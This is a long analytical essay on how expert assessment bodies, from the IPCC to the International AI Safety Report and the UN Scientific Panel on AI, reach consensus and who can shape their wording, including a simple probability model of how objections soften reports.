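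### What makes authors cautious

Scientists learn to value objectivity and self-control. Brysse and colleagues argue that this leads them to demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. Statistical convention has a similar effect. The usual 95% confidence threshold protects mainly against "Type 1" errors (reporting an effect that does not exist) rather than "Type 2" errors (missing a real one). That is reasonable when researchers can wait for more evidence, but missing a danger can do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

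Brysse and colleagues use the debate over what killed the dinosaurs to show that this caution does not come only from political pressure. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea of a giant meteorite, though no industry or government had a stake in the answer. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues would favour whichever hypothesis fitted the data and satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Although this is only one debate, it separates the effect of scientific habit from that of politics, which the climate examples cannot do.

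Political attacks can strengthen experts' habit of softening claims. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of ozone-destroying chemicals over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and even a scientist at another US agency hinted at "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". A hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did open over the Arctic in 2011.

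Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that experts' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of the reports, said each one had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, who had led the chapter attributing global warming to human activity. Shanklin's remark is the most direct evidence that reports are milder than their authors' beliefs, but it is one person's recollection.

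Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left had criticised scientists for being too undramatic. Since then, the *New York Times* has run an opinion piece, "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong" (2019), that accused scientists of underestimating the problem for decades.

All four members of Brysse's team also worked on *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes, Dale Jamieson and four colleagues. It covers the ice sheet again and adds two cases from outside climate science, the US government's acid rain programme of 1980 to 1991 and the assessments of ozone depletion that began in the 1970s. Stewart (2021) reports in a review of the book, also titled *Discerning Experts*, that the team interviewed 42 scientists.

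Members of the team summarise the book in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* (2019), which reports underestimation in all three cases. The team found no fraud or manipulation. They attributed much of the problem to "univocality", the felt need to speak with one voice. Many scientists feared that officials would mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Official institutions can add to this pressure. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues compare the UN Panel with older expert bodies in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), and note that institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged open communication of risks.

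The essay gives a simple example of how speaking with one voice can make a group's claims milder. Suppose most experts think a number lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can accept 1 to 10, so the group reports that range and leaves out the possibility of 100. This makes the claim milder because the outliers are all on the high side. If a few experts had thought the number might be close to zero, the same procedure would have removed their view too. Requiring agreement therefore removes extremes at either end, and it makes a report too mild only when the serious disagreement is about how bad things could get.

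The ozone and acid rain scientists also believed that an international assessment would look more objective than a national one. Working internationally let them be "even more scrupulous about avoiding any suggestion of policy recommendation", according to the book Stewart quotes.

Authors also tend to omit what they cannot calculate, as they did with ice flow and permafrost. They can do this without being timid. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt points out in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019) that nobody predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Chemists knew in theory about the reactions that caused it but thought them unimportant, so modellers left them out.

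Experts also anticipate how others will read the text. O'Reilly and colleagues, who watched the IPCC's sixth assessment from the inside, saw authors adopt diplomatic habits, including choosing wording that seemed neutral enough to be politically acceptable. Readers who exaggerate can make authors even more careful. When the IPCC published its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, activists turned one estimate into the slogan that the world had "twelve years left". This frustrated several authors, and some researchers wanted the IPCC to protect its credibility by contradicting the slogan.

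A view can also disappear from a report because its supporter stops arguing for it. Some authors were working in their third language, or missed evening discussions in the hotel bar because they had children with them or were staying somewhere cheaper. O'Reilly and colleagues concluded that established white men from Europe and North America often had too much influence on the final text, while authors with less status were more likely to give up. In a consensus process, others can easily mistake that silence for agreement.

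### Errors on the alarming side

Schmidt calls the evidence for least drama "weak tea". In his view, the examples show that authors preferred numbers to qualitative reasoning and should have explained the conditions on their forecasts better. He also names colleagues who were willing to make dramatic forecasts. Some extended a curve and announced the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and another team predicted global cooling in 2008. Schmidt says he criticised the sea ice forecasts because they had no physical basis, not out of a wish for less drama.

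But individual teams made these predictions, and the least-drama argument is mainly about assessments. Stefan Rahmstorf, who led one of the comparisons Brysse and colleagues used, replied beneath Schmidt's article that such scientists were exceptions. He thought people who make bold claims risk ridicule, and that writing by consensus favours "the lowest common denominator".

Assessments have also overstated dangers. The IPCC's 2007 report gave 2035 as the date by which the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely. Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, suggests that someone mistyped 2350, but this is a guess. The same report put 55% of the Netherlands below sea level, an error that came from the Dutch government. The correct figure is 26%. Two errors are too few to show that authors lean towards alarm. Still, several rounds of reviewers missed the glacier error, so scientists'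 dislike of drama does not reliably prevent dramatic claims.

Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* reports that scientists who reviewed the 2019 piece objected to its choice of examples. Overall warming had kept pace with projections. The 1990 report had predicted about 0.3 °C per decade, slightly more than occurred, partly because greenhouse gas emissions were lower than assumed. One reviewer, Amber Kerr, recalled a 1979 estimate of roughly 3 °C of warming by 2035, which now looks much too high. Another, Alexis Berg, agreed that polar ice was melting faster than early forecasts, but said those forecasts were cautious because scientists knew so little about ice at the time.

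A fairer test would score every projection in a report, using a list fixed before anyone knew the results. Brysse and colleagues had to rely on the subjects that earlier researchers had chosen, and people are more likely to check a forecast that seems to have failed. Much of the case for a general bias also comes from one overlapping group of researchers, who write repeatedly about the same ice sheet. They have shown convincingly how authors can end up with a mild text, but it is still uncertain whether assessments generally lean that way. The evidence is strongest for ice and sea level, where the authors left out something they could not calculate.

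### A simplified model of objections

Brysse and colleagues suspect that experts are more restrained in groups than individually. A simplified model with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose 40 experts consider a sentence, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting. If the group requires unanimity, the sentence survives with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%. If the group tolerates up to four objections, the probability is the sum of C(40, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(40−k) for k from 0 to 4, or about 95%, where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k objectors from 40 people.

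Real experts do not decide independently, because they share training, read the same papers and listen to each other. The next table varies how objections cluster but keeps the average at two per sentence.

| Who objects | Survival under unanimity | Survival with up to four objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people decide separately, each with a 5% chance | 13% | 95% |
| Ten blocs of four people, each bloc with a 5% chance | 60% | 91% |
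| Eight blocs of five people, each bloc with a 5% chance | 66% | 66% |
| All 40 people think alike, with a 5% chance | 95% | 95% |
| Two people always object and 38 never do | 0% | 100% |

When experts share views, a sentence is more likely to pass under unanimity, because their objections fall on fewer sentences. Shared views can make a sentence less likely to pass under the looser rule, which allows up to four objections, because a single bloc of five can block it. Two determined opponents can block every sentence under unanimity, but they are too few to block any under the looser rule.

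Discussion also changes the result. If half of the would-be objectors drop their objections, because a colleague persuades them or they tire of arguing, each person's chance of objecting falls to 2.5%. The sentence then passes under a unanimity rule 36% of the time.

Groups also reword sentences. Suppose the experts have a weaker version ready that each person has only a 1% chance of rejecting, and that anyone who rejects it would also reject the strong version. Under unanimity, the group publishes the strong version 13% of the time, the weak version 54% of the time and nothing 33% of the time. About four in five published sentences are the weak version, even though each expert had a 95% chance of accepting the strong one.

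By the same arithmetic, a slight preference for undramatic claims can become a large one. Suppose each expert has a 5% chance of objecting to an alarming sentence and a 1% chance of objecting to a reassuring one. If approval must be unanimous, the alarming sentence passes 13% of the time and the reassuring one 67% of the time. If the group allows four objections, the figures are 95% and almost 100%. The UN Panel, which also has 40 members, works by "broad consensus", so the size of the effect there depends on how many objections its members are willing to override.

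## Who can change the text of the International AI Safety Report?

The Chair of the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio, settles any disagreement about the text that remains after discussion. There is no vote, and one objector cannot block a sentence. Governments, companies and other reviewers can change the text only by persuading him or his writers. The UK government is better placed to do this than the others, because it commissioned the report and its staff handle many of the comments.

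### The rules of February 2024

Under the procedure set out by the UK government, the Chair has "final decision-making authority" over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the senior advisers, established researchers who guide the writers.

The nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel advise the Chair. They should meet at least twice while the team prepares a report. They comment on drafts and later receive a near-final version. The Chair and the secretariat are supposed to seek consensus among the nominees. If they fail, the Chair decides, and any nominee who still disagrees may have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

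A disputed sentence therefore stays in the AI report unless the Chair decides to change it, so a government gains nothing by stalling. At an IPCC plenary, a disputed sentence stays out of the summary until the objections stop. But a nominee who wants to add a sentence to the AI report also needs the Chair's agreement, and cannot force it in by building a coalition.

The secretariat's duties are mostly administrative, but several of them affect the text. Its staff advise the Chair on whom to recruit as writers, collect the nominees' comments, coordinate the edits that follow, and advise on making the report suitable for a policy audience. The Chair can reject their advice, but staff can still affect which comments he notices when they sort a large batch, and what the report emphasizes when they edit it for policymakers. These opportunities are not evidence that staff have slanted any edition.

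The rules also forbid policy recommendations, a limit that came from outside the writing team. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio wrote that the interim report made no recommendations "as requested". But Bengio's interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), cites the precautionary principle as a reason to seek agreement urgently and devote resources to the risks. That comes close to a recommendation, although it names no law or agency.

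Bengio later proposed adding policy options to the report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a record of a session at the India summit. Scientists would describe possible choices and their likely consequences without picking one. At the same session, Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, said that it deliberately avoids prescribing policy.

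Under the rules, the process should also be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality and security classification. This exception concerns how people produce the report and does not let secret evidence into the text. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) noted that the report had no mechanism for using classified or proprietary data.

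Outsiders can find out who commented on a draft but not what they wrote, so nobody can match the nominees' comments to countries the way Hughes did for the 2014 climate summary.

### Revisions and recorded dissent

The organisational rules and the dispute procedure applied only to the first report, which had an interim version in May 2024 and a full version in January 2025. The document called for a review before any later report. By July 2025 the UK government's notice described the second report, but the notice's log showed only one update since February 2024, a new list of nominees. The 2026 edition describes its own process without referring to the 2024 rules.

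The arrangements probably stayed much the same, since the Chair, nominees, senior advisers and secretariat all kept their roles. But it is uncertain whether nominees in 2026 had the same right to a published dissent as those in 2024.

Official descriptions of the nominees' role became more modest over time. In the interim report, Bengio thanked them for "initially shaping the report's scope" and later commenting on the full draft. The UK government went further, stating on its page for that report that the panel had overseen the work. In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) described the panel as providing "technical feedback only", and the 2026 edition uses the same phrase. The nominees' role may have shrunk by then, or the team may have described the old role more carefully, which would suit governments that do not want to appear responsible for the findings.

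The interim report's "Differing views" section contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who worked for the country's national research funder. In the first, he called the tone "excessively negative". He thought the language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

In his second note, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information. He also wanted them to cover the range of regulatory approaches and discuss pre-deployment human rights assessments of AI systems. He considered the lack of material on these assessments a significant omission.

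The next edition, the full report that the UK government published in January 2025, said more about benefits. Its opening pages say that AI helps people and organisations in most of its applications, a statement missing from the matching passage in the interim report. This addition fits Seoighe's first complaint, but other reviewers may have made the same point in private. His request about human rights assessments had less visible effect, since no section heading in the 2025 edition mentions them.

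Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a section on differing views in its table of contents, though dissent could still appear in footnotes. Even if there are no dissenting notes, some nominees may have disagreed but decided that a point was not worth a public objection under their own name and their country's.

### How the 2026 draft moved through review

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the previous edition, advised the Chair during this phase. The UK government's 4 July 2025 list of nominees still showed Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination".

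According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30 people then wrote the chapters, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The team combined the chapters into one draft and sent it to the nominees, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair then considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

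Suppose an early draft says that AI gives substantial help to people who carry out cyberattacks. A specialist might point out a study that the writers missed. A nominee from a government ministry might object that "substantial" is too strong, and a company might reply that its safeguards have blocked most attempts. The writers could add the study, keep the word "substantial", and mention the safeguards while warning that the company has an interest in the claim. Under the published procedure, none of these reviewers could force the writers to decide differently.

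Nominees may also pass on other people's views. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reports that Seoighe described himself as a conduit for AI experts in Ireland. A comment submitted under one nominee's name may therefore come from several specialists or from officials in a ministry.

Bengio excluded companies from work on the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He reversed this for the full report because companies had driven most of the recent advances and had also contributed research on managing the risks. He invited companies and civil society organisations to submit evidence.

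| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with nominees | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Organisations with nominees | EU, UN | EU, UN, OECD | EU, UN, OECD |
| Companies listed as reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |
| Section on differing views | Yes, with two notes | No | No |
| Ministers who wrote forewords | UK, South Korea | UK, France | UK, India |

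The companies that reviewed the 2026 draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which was not on the 2025 list. These companies know things about their own models that outsiders do not, so their corrections can make the text more accurate. They also have a commercial interest in how it describes their products and safeguards. About 30 civil society organisations reviewed the draft as well. The reviewers and writers overlap somewhat. For example, the French organisation SaferAI is listed as a reviewer, and one of the three chapter leads works there.

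### What "full discretion" leaves open

Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Together with the phrase "technical feedback only", this means that nobody outside the team could order a change or veto a sentence. Outsiders could still influence the text, since the team asked for comments intending to use some of them. Joint discretion differs slightly from the 2024 rules, which gave the Chair alone the final say in a dispute with his writers.

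The word "technical" limits the arguments a nominee can make, but it doesn't show why the nominee is making them. A nominee whose government dislikes a finding can object that the evidence for it is weak, and may be right. IPCC delegates do something similar when they present a political objection as a question of accuracy or balance. The AI report's writers can check such comments against the research, but outsiders cannot see how often the writers accepted them or how often the evidence was weak.

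Bengio has also used his position to add text after the writing ended. The team finished the first full report on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then published early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult programming and reasoning tests. Before the report came out on 29 January, Bengio added a Chair's note about these results and about R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that month. The note warned that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its risk assessments. A plenary of 195 governments could hardly have approved such a note in time.

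The UK government has more ways to influence the report than any other government. It chose Bengio as Chair, and the Crown owns the copyright. Nine of the 14 members of the 2026 secretariat worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. The AI Security Institute also tests AI models, so it helps run an assessment of its own field. The UK's nominee in July 2025, Chris Johnson, was chief scientific adviser in the government department responsible for the report.

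Governments also have some say over whether Bengio remains Chair. The UK government said it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a long-term international home for the report, and that Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025. Governments cannot overrule the Chair on a sentence, but they could in principle replace one whose reports they disliked.

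None of this shows that the UK changed any finding. Bengio wrote that the UK's agreement to give the scientists "complete independence" had been important to him. Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, also called the 2025 edition independent in a letter to a parliamentary committee. But the scientists controlled the wording because the UK government agreed to let them, and they might lose that control if a different government took over the project.

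Ministers influence how the report is presented by writing its forewords. Each edition has one from the UK and one from the country hosting the next summit. In the 2026 edition, India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called fair access to computing power and data "essential". The ban on policy recommendations would have prevented the experts from taking that position. The forewords are therefore best read as statements by the ministers who signed them.

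The effect of wanting to keep countries involved is harder to trace. Under the 2024 rules, the Chair was to seek consensus among nominees, and the report's standing depends partly on how many countries take part. Bengio therefore has a reason to accept a milder phrase if it satisfies a nominee and is nearly as accurate. Outsiders cannot identify any sentence he softened for this reason, because neither the comments nor the successive drafts are public. The risk is greatest where the evidence does not settle the wording, such as whether to call a danger "serious" or "significant".

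### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States took part in the first two editions, with Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce as its nominee. By July 2025, the UK government listed Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, as its nominee. The panel still had 30 countries in the second Key Update that November, but the 2026 edition, published in February, listed 29 and did not include the United States.

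Bengio told TIME that month that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. The reason is not known, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to TIME's request for comment. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments more generally, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

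It is unclear what the United States declined to sign, since neither the 2024 rules nor the 2026 edition's account of its process mentions a signing step. "Backing" seems to mean that a government nominates an expert and lets its country appear on the published list. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the official press release, describes the report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" but does not claim that the governments themselves back the findings.

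The disclaimers in the first two editions state that the report "does not represent" the views of the governments that supported it. The 2026 edition uses "does not necessarily represent", which allows for governments that agree. A country on the list has therefore helped review the report without committing to its conclusions. Likewise, the absence of the United States from the list does not show that it rejects any particular finding.

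The US government's refusal could not stop publication, because the report needs neither a vote nor the backing of a minimum number of countries. Researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon still helped to write the 2026 edition, and most of the leading American AI companies reviewed it. But the report lost the US government's name and any help the government might have given in promoting the findings.

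The US government commented on earlier versions before it pulled out, and the team may have adopted some of its suggestions by then. The published list of 29 countries therefore doesn't reliably show which governments influenced the wording.

One refusal did little damage to the process, but several would weaken the report's claim to be international. The Chair could then have a stronger reason to accommodate the remaining governments, or he could be freer to ignore those that seemed likely to leave anyway. One case is too few to tell which is more likely.

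### Criticisms of the process

The most detailed criticism came from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group held in July 2024. Pouget and colleagues wrote afterwards that "the UK government unilaterally established the procedures" and gave the Chair full editorial control. They added that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part. They also criticised the limited subject matter and the focus on risks, when many countries care at least as much about the benefits of AI.

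The UK government says instead that the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed on the procedures. Both accounts can be right if the UK wrote the rules and the Chair and the panel then accepted them. Even so, countries that accept finished rules have less influence over them than countries that negotiate each rule.

The criticism about participation still applies in part. The 2026 reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia, so the writers heard from a wider range of organisations than in 2024. But the group of countries with nominees has stayed almost the same since the Bletchley summit. A government outside that group cannot nominate anyone, even if organisations from its region review the draft.

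Pouget and colleagues also complained that the interim report's process gave the public no way to submit views. Bengio's call for evidence from companies and civil society partly addressed this, but it did not open the process to everyone, and it gave companies an influence that he had earlier thought unwise.

The critics described the report's limitations as "inevitable compromises" in such a new and urgent project, and did not want to abolish it. They recommended an annual assessment led mainly by independent scientists, alongside a separate UN process with more government involvement. They had some inside knowledge because one of them, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, was also a writer on the report.

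The Chair's authority lets the report come out quickly and prevents any government from deleting a finding. It also makes the text depend heavily on one person's judgement about which evidence is convincing and which comments deserve a response. The rules partly address this by requiring the writers to explain where experts disagree. In the 2025 edition, the contributors acknowledged that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". Readers cannot compare the disagreements the writers chose to describe with the objections reviewers sent.

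## What did UN member states allow their AI panel to study and say?

In General Assembly resolution 79/325, member states barred the UN Panel from military subjects, asked it to summarise existing research and told it not to prescribe policy. Within those limits, the Panel chooses its own topics and controls its own wording. The resolution's published drafts show that governments wrote some of the strictest limits late in the negotiations, in June and July 2025.

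### Seven months of drafting

Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gathered governments' views from consultations in January and February. A "zero draft" followed on 19 March, and four revisions came out before the Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August.

The zero draft gave the Panel a longer list of subjects. The Panel was to assess the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI and identify "model biases" (quoted in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments on the draft, ICC 2025). By 4 June, the list no longer included capabilities or model biases. This made little difference, because the Panel's first report discusses capabilities at length and describes how badly AI models work in most languages. The Panel can still cover a subject that governments drop from a list if the remaining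 words are broad enough, but an explicit exclusion is much harder to get around.

The table compares the last three drafts with the UN General Assembly's final text. The Global Digital Compact is the 2024 agreement in which governments decided to create the Panel.

| | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, 24 June | Fourth revision, 17 July | Final text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Comes up only in a description of the Global Digital Compact | Outside the resolution | Outside the Panel's activities too | As in July |
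| Meetings with the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Disclosure of candidates' interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Governments' nominees | "Due consideration", along with other nominees | As before | No mention | "Due consideration" |
| Most members allowed | No limit | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
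| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public |
| Future of the Panel | Assembly will review it | Assembly may decide whether it continues | As before | As before |

Some of these changes protect the Panel from outside interests. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital between the second and third revisions, warned of "serious concerns" about transparency and human rights. A week later, the third revision made disclosure compulsory and donations public. The drafts don't show who asked for either change.

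### Where the military exclusion ends

The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June used the term "non-military" only to describe the Compact. The next draft, the UN General Assembly text of 24 June, said that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted this explicit clarification. Because the clarification covered only the resolution, the Panel could have argued that its reports could still mention armed forces. The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July ruled this out by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept the change.

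The limit is in the resolution's preamble, which gives background, and not in the numbered paragraphs that contain the decisions. The Panel treats it as binding anyway. In a note on its mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes the words added in July 2025 as its reason for leaving out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons.

The note also excludes harmful uses of chemistry and biology that fall within the "military domain". The resolution never mentions chemistry or biology, so the Panel drew this boundary itself. It is a natural reading, since an army's biological weapons belong to the military domain as much as its drones do.

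But the boundary is hard to apply. Terrorists' use of AI to design a pathogen is within the Panel's scope, but a government's biological weapons programme is not. The report lists malicious use by "non-State actors" among the subjects on which the evidence is still too weak for confident conclusions. The note leaves unclear whether the Panel may cover a government secretly helping a terrorist group, or defence laboratory research that could help criminals. The Panel could instead have assessed how much AI helps anyone make a pathogen, because much of the science is the same whoever does it.

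The note does not mention cyberattacks, which raise the same problem. Bengio addressed them on 19 June 2026, when he and Ressa briefed the General Assembly. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the session and may contain errors. Russia had insisted that the report deal only with non-military AI. Bengio agreed that the mandate required this, but said that knowledge useful to armies can also help criminals and terrorists, and that the report would cover those uses.

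### Research summaries without advice

The Panel's main task is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It can add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. The zero draft, quoted in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), already included a yearly report "synthesizing key AI research trends".

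Relying on existing research makes the Panel slow to assess new dangers. Bengio told the Assembly that studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies release the technology without waiting for them. He warned governments that some evidence they wanted would be missing "simply because it doesn't exist yet". A risk may therefore get little coverage in the report because researchers haven't studied it yet. The Panel does name seven areas where the evidence is too thin or uneven, including the effects of AI on jobs and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

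The resolution does not define "research" or require peer review. This lets the Panel use recent material, but some of what its report cites comes from companies describing their own products. The reference list includes journal articles, preprints, news stories and documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The word "non-prescriptive" entered the text on 4 June 2025, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), which tracked the drafts for civil society groups. A year later, several governments seemed to want the opposite. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (the UN's bloc of developing countries) and China, asked on 19 June whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China made a similar request. India supported the group's statement but warned the Panel against becoming "a forum for political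 negotiation or policy prescription".

The EU asked what the Panel would do if its findings clearly pointed to a need for action. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because it would otherwise become "very quickly politicized". He said it would supply evidence about what is at stake, and governments would weigh this against their own values.

The published report sometimes comes close to giving advice. It describes the existing venues for dialogue between AI companies, governments and scientists as partial, says that "more sustained processes are needed", and calls a UN platform "one promising option". These statements favour some responses over others, though they don't commit anyone to a particular law. A report on governance probably can't avoid this completely.

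Governments also set aside a political text to agree on among themselves. The June drafts promised first a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact and then a separate resolution. The July draft called for negotiations on a declaration. The final text asks only for consultations to agree on "common understandings". Governments can therefore bargain over that document without changing the Panel's report.

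### Who chose the members

Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the developing countries he represented wanted governments to supervise it loosely and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it.

An early compromise would have had a committee of 20 choose the panel's members. In the draft of 15 May, described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), member states would have nominated and elected half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest. By 4 June the committee had been dropped, and the Secretary-General would instead recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint to the panel.

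The Secretary-General makes the most important selection when he narrows thousands of applicants to 40. The Assembly then has little choice, because his list has exactly as many names as there are seats. He must consider applicants' expertise, disciplines, regions and gender, and include people from countries at different levels of technological development. He must also give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. In the June drafts, this requirement also applied to "other nominations", but when the phrase returned in the final text, it covered only governments' nominees.

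The resulting Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Oweke notes that four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

These rules affect content by bringing in people who care about different subjects. Ressa told the Assembly that members from developing countries pressed the Panel to look for opportunities as well as risks, and that the Panel had paid significant attention to languages. The report notes, for example, that machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A less international group might have missed this error.

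The Secretary-General proposed his list of members on 4 February 2026. The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but it "voted to formally appoint" the members, as Minkara records for the UN's information centre in Washington. The United States objected but could not keep Americans off the Panel, because members serve in a personal capacity and do not need their government's support. The vote gave no government power over the report's wording, and the resolution has no procedure for removing a member whose conclusions a government dislikes.

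### Meetings, money and renewal

The Co-Chairs held their first session with the Assembly twelve days before the first report came out, so the comments came too late to change much of it, though they could affect the next one. About 30 countries, four regional or political groups and the Holy See spoke; the United States did not. South Korea's delegate said the Co-Chairs had shared only "the skeletons" of the report and asked to see it before the Geneva meeting.

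The governments mostly tried to influence the Panel's priorities. India wanted the Panel to give AI's benefits to developing countries as much attention as its risks. The EU proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs. France urged the Panel not to be afraid of sounding the alarm. The Panel is free to ignore these requests, but it wrote in its report that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". That offer goes beyond the resolution and could gradually give governments more control over the Panel's agenda.

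Funding could also influence the Panel. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In his briefing, Bengio asked for money for in-person meetings. He considered one held in Madrid in April vital to finishing the report. Relying on donations gives the Panel a reason to stay on good terms with donors, but there is no sign that any of them affected a finding.

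According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members' terms run until 11 February 2029. The Assembly is due to review the Panel at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, so governments could end or change the Panel's work before those terms expire. The resolution doesn't specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision, but the Panel would probably continue because it has no end date.

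### How 40 people reached "broad consensus"

According to the report's disclaimer, the Panel had "full discretion" over what to include, the content represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". A member's name on the report is therefore weak evidence that they agree with any particular sentence.

Much of this wording comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an earlier UN group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. That report used nearly the same sentences but claimed a "majority consensus". The Panel replaced "majority" with "broad", which sounds more demanding but is vaguer. The Panel's disclaimer does not specify how many members have to agree.

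Bengio described the process to the Assembly. The Panel's members chose seven themes and formed a working group for each. They could all read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole Panel met weekly. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each theme, handled urgent editorial decisions.

In Madrid, the members discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion could hold up the whole report. They agreed that each member would review the finished text and either approve it or have a disagreement stated at the end. Nobody recorded a disagreement. Bengio concluded that no individual could veto the majority's view.

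On paper, this is closer to a rule that tolerates some objections than to unanimity, so a lone objector should not be able to remove a sentence. The difference may be smaller in practice. Bengio said that the members "managed to negotiate" until no dissent was left to record, but the published text does not show whether they persuaded the doubters with evidence or weakened sentences until the doubters could accept them.

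Ressa thought the need for agreement had made the report milder. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She told governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Few people are better placed to know, and she said this openly before the report came out. But she also wanted governments to act, and ended one of her answers by urging them to have courage. "The floor" is a fair description only for members whose concerns went beyond those in the text. If others found the text too alarming, negotiation would have moved it away from their views too. The Panel has not published earlier drafts that would show whether negotiation made the text more or less alarming.

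### The critique from Umeå

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the Panel had not shown it was independent of either governments or industry. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she was not hostile to the idea.

Their strongest complaint is that the report presents a "smoothed broad consensus", when a panel of 40 people from different fields should be expected to disagree and should show where. They say the mandate explicitly requires this, but the requirement comes from the report's own introduction, not the resolution. The introduction describes the Panel's job as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". That arguably makes the criticism more serious, because the Panel fell short of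 a standard it set for itself.

The Panel reported some disagreements among researchers. For example, it says that economic forecasts diverge because they make different assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI. Ressa had told the Assembly that if a member could not support a formulation, the "dissent stays visible". It may have been visible to the other members, but readers cannot see where the 40 members disagreed with each other.

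The critics also object that the Panel did not explain its choice of topics. They think it put advanced AI and catastrophic risk first and covered the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems much less thoroughly. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of its best-known members.

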